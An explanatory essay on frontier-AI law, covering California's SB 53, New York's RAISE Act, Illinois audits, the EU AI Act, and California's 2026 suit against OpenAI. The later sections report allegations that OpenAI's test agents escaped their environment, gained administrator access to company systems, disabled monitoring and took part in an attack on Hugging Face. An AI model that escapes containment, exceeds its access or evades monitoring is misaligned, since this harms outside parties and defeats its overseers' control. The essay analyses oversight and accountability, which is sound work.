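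A later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. One plausible reason it did better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own factory and injures its own workers, whereas routine pollution mainly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary promises worked better when breaking them also hurt the company.

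Some AI risks, like explosions at a chemical plant, would harm the company itself. A company has good reason to stop its agents from attacking its own servers, even without a law. It has much weaker financial reasons to spend months on safeguards against biological weapons. The chemical industry later made outside certification compulsory for members. The White House Accord also requires an outside assessment, but it sets no penalty for a company that does badly.

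### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties from January 2026. The full set of duties applies to large frontier developers, which the law defines as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

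The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security for model weights, outside assessment and internal use of models. But the law mostly requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. It doesn't set a threshold or a minimum standard for safeguards. A company could probably meet the outside assessment requirement by describing a very modest arrangement.

The company also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. This rule could matter more than the duty to follow the framework, because a company accused of a breach usually denies it. A false denial may be a second violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could use this exemption in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, since it openly explained its reading of the framework on the day of the launch.

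A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator should be able to read the redacted passages three years later, even though the public can't.

SB 53 is much weaker on what happens inside the company. A large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, but it will combine and anonymize the information, so readers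 won't learn which companies had the incidents.

Many serious incidents fall outside SB 53's reporting requirement. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

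OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The request is a good sign, but OpenAI has already improved its own monitoring and would gain from having its competitors follow the same rules.

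Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A watchdog like the Midas Project can find and publicise an apparent breach but can't collect a fine. The chance of punishment therefore depends on how many cases the Attorney General's office has the time and evidence to bring.

California considered much larger penalties. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model with $500 million of training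 compute, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones, enough to change the imagined company's calculation if punishment was reasonably likely.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days, and its maximum penalty for repeated violations is higher.

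Illinois addresses verification more directly than California, which does not require audits. Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires them annually from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give what the California Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement. The first Illinois audits are still more than a year away, and their value will depend largely on how independent the auditors are and what they can see. If a company's framework is vague, even a clean audit report could be very weak evidence of safety.

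The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever a developer has promised, so the European Commission can ask whether the developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it followed its own plan.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The AI Office receives the full reports, but the public may see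 only a summary.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, make no materially false statements about compliance | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
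| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The European penalty is the only one of the three that grows with the company. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the 3% maximum is $600 million. A 5% chance of paying that would cancel out the imagined company's $30 million gain. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum for one rushed launch, but it could still choose a fine large enough for an executive to notice.

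The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company for refusing to supply information, which matters for *p* because a company with something to hide would otherwise do best by keeping its records closed. Whether these powers deter anyone will depend on how often the Commission uses them, and it has had them for only a few months.

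### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's commercial company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about the safety of its testing. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections that it kept on its released models. The state says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical parts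 of them.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with many people's rights. The state argues that testing without proper safeguards isn't valuable enough to society to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

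Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on its first page, and its introduction alleges that OpenAI did not follow "its own internal policies" without mentioning SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a business practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Unfair Competition Law also has no exemption for misleading statements made in good faith. The state has to show that people were likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them.

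The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If the court in OpenAI's case counted each misled customer as a violation, 12,000 penalties of $2,500 would come to $30 million. If it counted only the misleading statements, the total could be tiny.

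The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a similar claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law didn't suit the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case differs from both because the state mainly objects to tests inside the company rather than a product people bought.

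OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singled out the company. He also told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. These steps are relevant to whether a court order against OpenAI is still needed, but they don't answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading. Similar incidents at competitors wouldn't make those assurances true either.

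Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is based on OpenAI's own count of losses of control during testing, though his wording could suggest that OpenAI's agents had carried out 80 cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### The argument over the subpoenas

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Pusateri said then that OpenAI looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the attack and the company's response.

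The complaint says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of the incidents. According to the state, the only private material OpenAI sent was redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Less than two months passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and a company could reasonably need longer to collect and check records of more than 80 incidents. But a company that has already counted the incidents shouldn't need that long to list them with their dates and the systems affected. OpenAI could help its case by saying publicly what it offered to hand over and when.

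On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the state's account is right, the company withheld from the Attorney General the kind of information it had just promised to be more open about. That could support the claim that its assurances are deceptive, though the framework may not commit OpenAI to disclosing every incident or detail.

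### What a court could reveal

If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can demand relevant documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. OpenAI can object, but a judge decides who is right and can penalise the company for refusing an order. The access that METR and Apollo have received differs mainly in that the company negotiates the terms.

A court could order OpenAI to produce its records of each loss of control, including when staff noticed it and whom they told. Those records could show whether OpenAI missed the warning signs in July or saw them and continued testing. Approval emails and testimony could establish who approved the test conditions and whether staff followed the company's procedures, two questions that METR's investigation left open.

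Court disclosure could also help trace the warnings that two employees reportedly gave months before the attack. Assessors would struggle to do this without access to OpenAI's internal Slack, but a judge could order the company to hand over the messages, and the employees and executives could testify about what they said. The state could also compare drafts of OpenAI's public assurances with what engineers were telling the company at the time, which no voluntary evaluation has done.

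A lawsuit may not make the evidence public. A judge can keep trade secrets and security details confidential, OpenAI doesn't have to hand over confidential advice from its lawyers, and the two sides might settle before a trial. Disclosure can also take years. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the public didn't hear former executives testify about the safety reviews until 2026. A court also rules only on the claims before it, so it wouldn't check the whole Preparedness Framework as a compliance reviewer could.

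The suit could have consequences before any verdict. If a judge ordered OpenAI to prove that its test environments were secure before running more experiments, the delay could cost far more than any fine under SB 53. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a similar order, which would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

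But lawsuits can also discourage companies from being open. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and a November research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers might decide it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to let an evaluator write them down. One remedy would be to lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches and raise penalties for companies that hide theirs.
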